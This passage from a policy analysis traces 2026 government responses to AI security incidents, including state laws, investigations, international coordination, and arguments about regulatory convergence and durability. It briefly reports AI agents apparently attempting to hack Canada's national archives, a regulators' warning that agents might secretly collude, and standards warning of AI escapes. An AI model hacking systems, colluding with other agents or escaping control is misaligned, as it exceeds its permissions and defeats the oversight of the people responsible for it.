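| Early September | US House | Two members introduce a bill on AI agent security | Incidents |
| September | California | Governor signs two laws on AI auditors | Both; the bills were older, but OpenAI stopped opposing them |
| 14 September | China | Standards committee publishes Framework 3.0 | Both; a yearly revision with new warnings about escapes |
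| 22 September | Canada | AI minister discusses a global safety board with the G7 | Unclear |
| 25 September | US and China | Governments announce an incident channel | Both; they had agreed to hold talks in May |
| 29 September | US federal government | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Probably incidents |
| 30 September | California | Attorney general subpoenas OpenAI, then sues on 16 November | Incidents |
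| 16 October | China | Ministries propose export controls and start registration | Unclear |
| 6 November | EU | Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | Incidents |
| 10 November | Australia | Government announces a planned law | Incidents |
| 30 November | Britain | Prime minister proposes the Manchester Compact | Both; faster AI progress also alarmed him |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the disclosure could not have prompted it. The bill was already waiting for his signature when *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described it on 9 June. At the signing, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House did mention an earlier warning, Anthropic's Mythos model.

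Canada also made its proposal before it was told the news that would most obviously explain it. Ortutay reports that the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September about AI agents' apparent attempts to hack its national archives. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, had taken the idea of a board to the G7 six days earlier, though news from other countries may still have influenced him.

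The cause of China's export proposal is harder to identify. The Ministry of Commerce gave safety reasons, but The Straits Times notes that China regularly revises its list of controlled technologies. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in the same article, saw the proposal as a signal of economic strength in fields where Chinese companies are advancing.

#### Fast investigations and slow legislation

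The quickest responses came from officials who could use existing powers. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, the first 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI 18 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and Alabama's followed with a subpoena on 20 August. The letter relied on consumer protection and privacy law because, according to *Media Monitor*, state AI laws don't let governments demand information about anything short of a catastrophe.

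ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that more than 20 attorneys general also pressed Congress to regulate large models urgently. In early September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, responded to the Hugging Face breach with a bill to create security standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). In November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues say it will investigate the causes of future incidents and report to Congress, which could shorten the delay next time.

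Britain moved more slowly. Four British regulators warned in March that AI agents might secretly collude, but in August GlobalCapital's opinion piece *The UK needs better AI governance* complained that the country still had no regulatory framework in sight. The prime minister's proposal came more than four months after the Hugging Face disclosure.

The incidents moved investigations, bills and diplomacy in the same direction, but by early December none of the governments in the table had responded by enacting a new safety or audit duty for frontier developers. This could simply reflect how long legislation takes. The incidents also did limited damage, so the response to them is weak evidence of what governments would do after an accident that killed people.

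### Which governments are most closely linked?

California, New York and Illinois are the most closely linked, mainly through imitation. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match all three states' rules. According to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so companies have a strong reason to use one set of procedures. The link is strongest at level 1, and weaker at level 2 because only Illinois requires an annual audit. Other Democratic states are more likely to copy these laws than to write their own.

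Decisions in Australia, Britain and the EU could become closely linked at level 2, because all three deal with the same American companies and would need similar evaluations. Australia may rely partly on foreign evaluations, so a British law that made testing compulsory would give it better evidence. The link could weaken if some governments relied on the others' laws instead of passing their own, but each still needs its own power to demand reports and penalise companies. The EU also has level 3 powers, and if it used one, the others would have a precedent and evidence of how developers respond.

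Britain seems less aligned with the United States on AI than it was in 2025, when both refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. Associated Press (2026) contrasts Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for global guardrails in November with Trump's claim that AI needs only a "strong and smart" president. The EU hopes the midterm results will bring American policy closer to its own. Several bills in Congress resemble European rules on testing, but a presidential veto could keep American policy different from the EU's until 2029.

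The United States and China are linked at level 4 mainly by inaction, because neither wants to limit training while the other continues. If one did limit training, the other might follow or might try to take the lead. Level 1 is more promising, because the planned incident channel gives each government a reason to make its own companies report incidents. But similar language should not count as agreement on stricter rules. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the two governments discussed human control of AI at the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

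### Robin Hanson's case for worldwide convergence

The economist Robin Hanson thinks regulation is highly correlated across countries. In *The World Forager Elite*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, he asks how over-regulation in the United States could have held back nuclear power and aviation when dozens of other countries could have chosen differently. If countries simply competed, one country's restriction should have made the technology more attractive to the rest.

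Hanson argues that educated elites around the world talk to one another and form a consensus, which regulators then follow. An official who departs from common practice gets most of the blame if something goes wrong, while one who follows it can say that everyone else did the same. Hanson compares this to bands of foragers, who settled disputes by gossiping until they agreed and then punished dissenters with a loss of status. His examples include radio spectrum, human cloning and the sudden adoption of lockdowns in 2020. He concludes that "policy has varied far more across time than across space".

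On this view, governments would be slow to restrict AI, then do so almost together once elite opinion changed. The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. Within a few months, leaders in Beijing, London, Helsinki and Ottawa all discussed human control or outside testing, and the Finnish–Norwegian appeal drew signatures from 20 countries. But leaders could use the same language without passing similar laws, and the American president openly rejected the consensus.

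Readers of Hanson's post offered other explanations for convergence. One argued that politicians regulate after disasters because victims' families and their lawyers demand it, so elites have little to do with it. Another thought that rules in any industry naturally move toward best practice. Either process could make countries act alike without a worldwide elite. The first explanation fits the American lawsuits of 2026 quite well, since they followed particular breaches.

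Hanson's choice of examples is also a weakness. Germany and China responded very differently to the same nuclear accident, and countries have been split over GM crops for decades. Hanson suggests that nuclear power may be a special case, because its closeness to nuclear weapons gave the major powers a reason to press other countries. He also cites his colleague John Nye's point that the first few countries to develop a technology often set rules that cautious regulators elsewhere later copy. For AI, those countries are the United States and China, and neither limits training. A strong worldwide consensus could therefore be to restrict AI very little.

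### Could joint regulation hold back AI for long?

Even governments that restrict AI together must keep the restriction in place. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered whether regulation could stop AI from greatly accelerating economic growth. They accepted that large training runs are fairly easy to regulate and that visible failures might scare people into action. They nevertheless judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth, for these reasons:

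- AI that could replace human workers would be worth far more than most technologies that governments have restricted, so the temptation to allow it would be very strong.
- A country with better AI might gain a large military advantage, which would make international coordination imperfect.
- Better algorithms and cheaper chips would steadily reduce the cost of training, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance.

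They expected the result to look more like nuclear arms control than like nuclear energy regulation, with some agreements but continued proliferation. Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and the government had given up by the 1840s.

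The argument about falling costs is the strongest of the three. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for computer vision, in which the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 9 or every 16 months. If similar rates applied to other AI, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would need, three years later:

- at the faster rate: 10²⁷ ÷ 2^(36/9) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵
- at the slower rate: 10²⁷ ÷ 2^(36/16) ≈ 2 × 10²⁶

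More countries could then afford the training run, so a joint limit would need more members. In the example with a common shock, the chance that every required jurisdiction acts falls from 10.8% with three jurisdictions to about 4.5% with six. An early agreement could start with fewer governments but would probably have to expand later.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is less discouraging than it sounds. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The forum post *defeatism on ai regulation is counter productive* points out that governments created international nuclear law at the height of the Cold War. It also cites China's binding AI rules as proof that competition doesn't prevent regulation. This example is weaker because the rules mainly govern services offered to the public and don't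 limit how powerful a model a company may train.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, another forum post, argues that ordinary regulation can restrain even a promising technology. It suggests that few people in 1978 would have believed that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. But China kept building reactors, and a similar pattern in AI would let a rival take the lead.

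Erdil and Besiroglu also allowed that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but doubted that it could do so for several decades. A joint limit lasting only a few years would be consistent with their forecast, and it could still be valuable if researchers used the time to find better ways of controlling AI agents.
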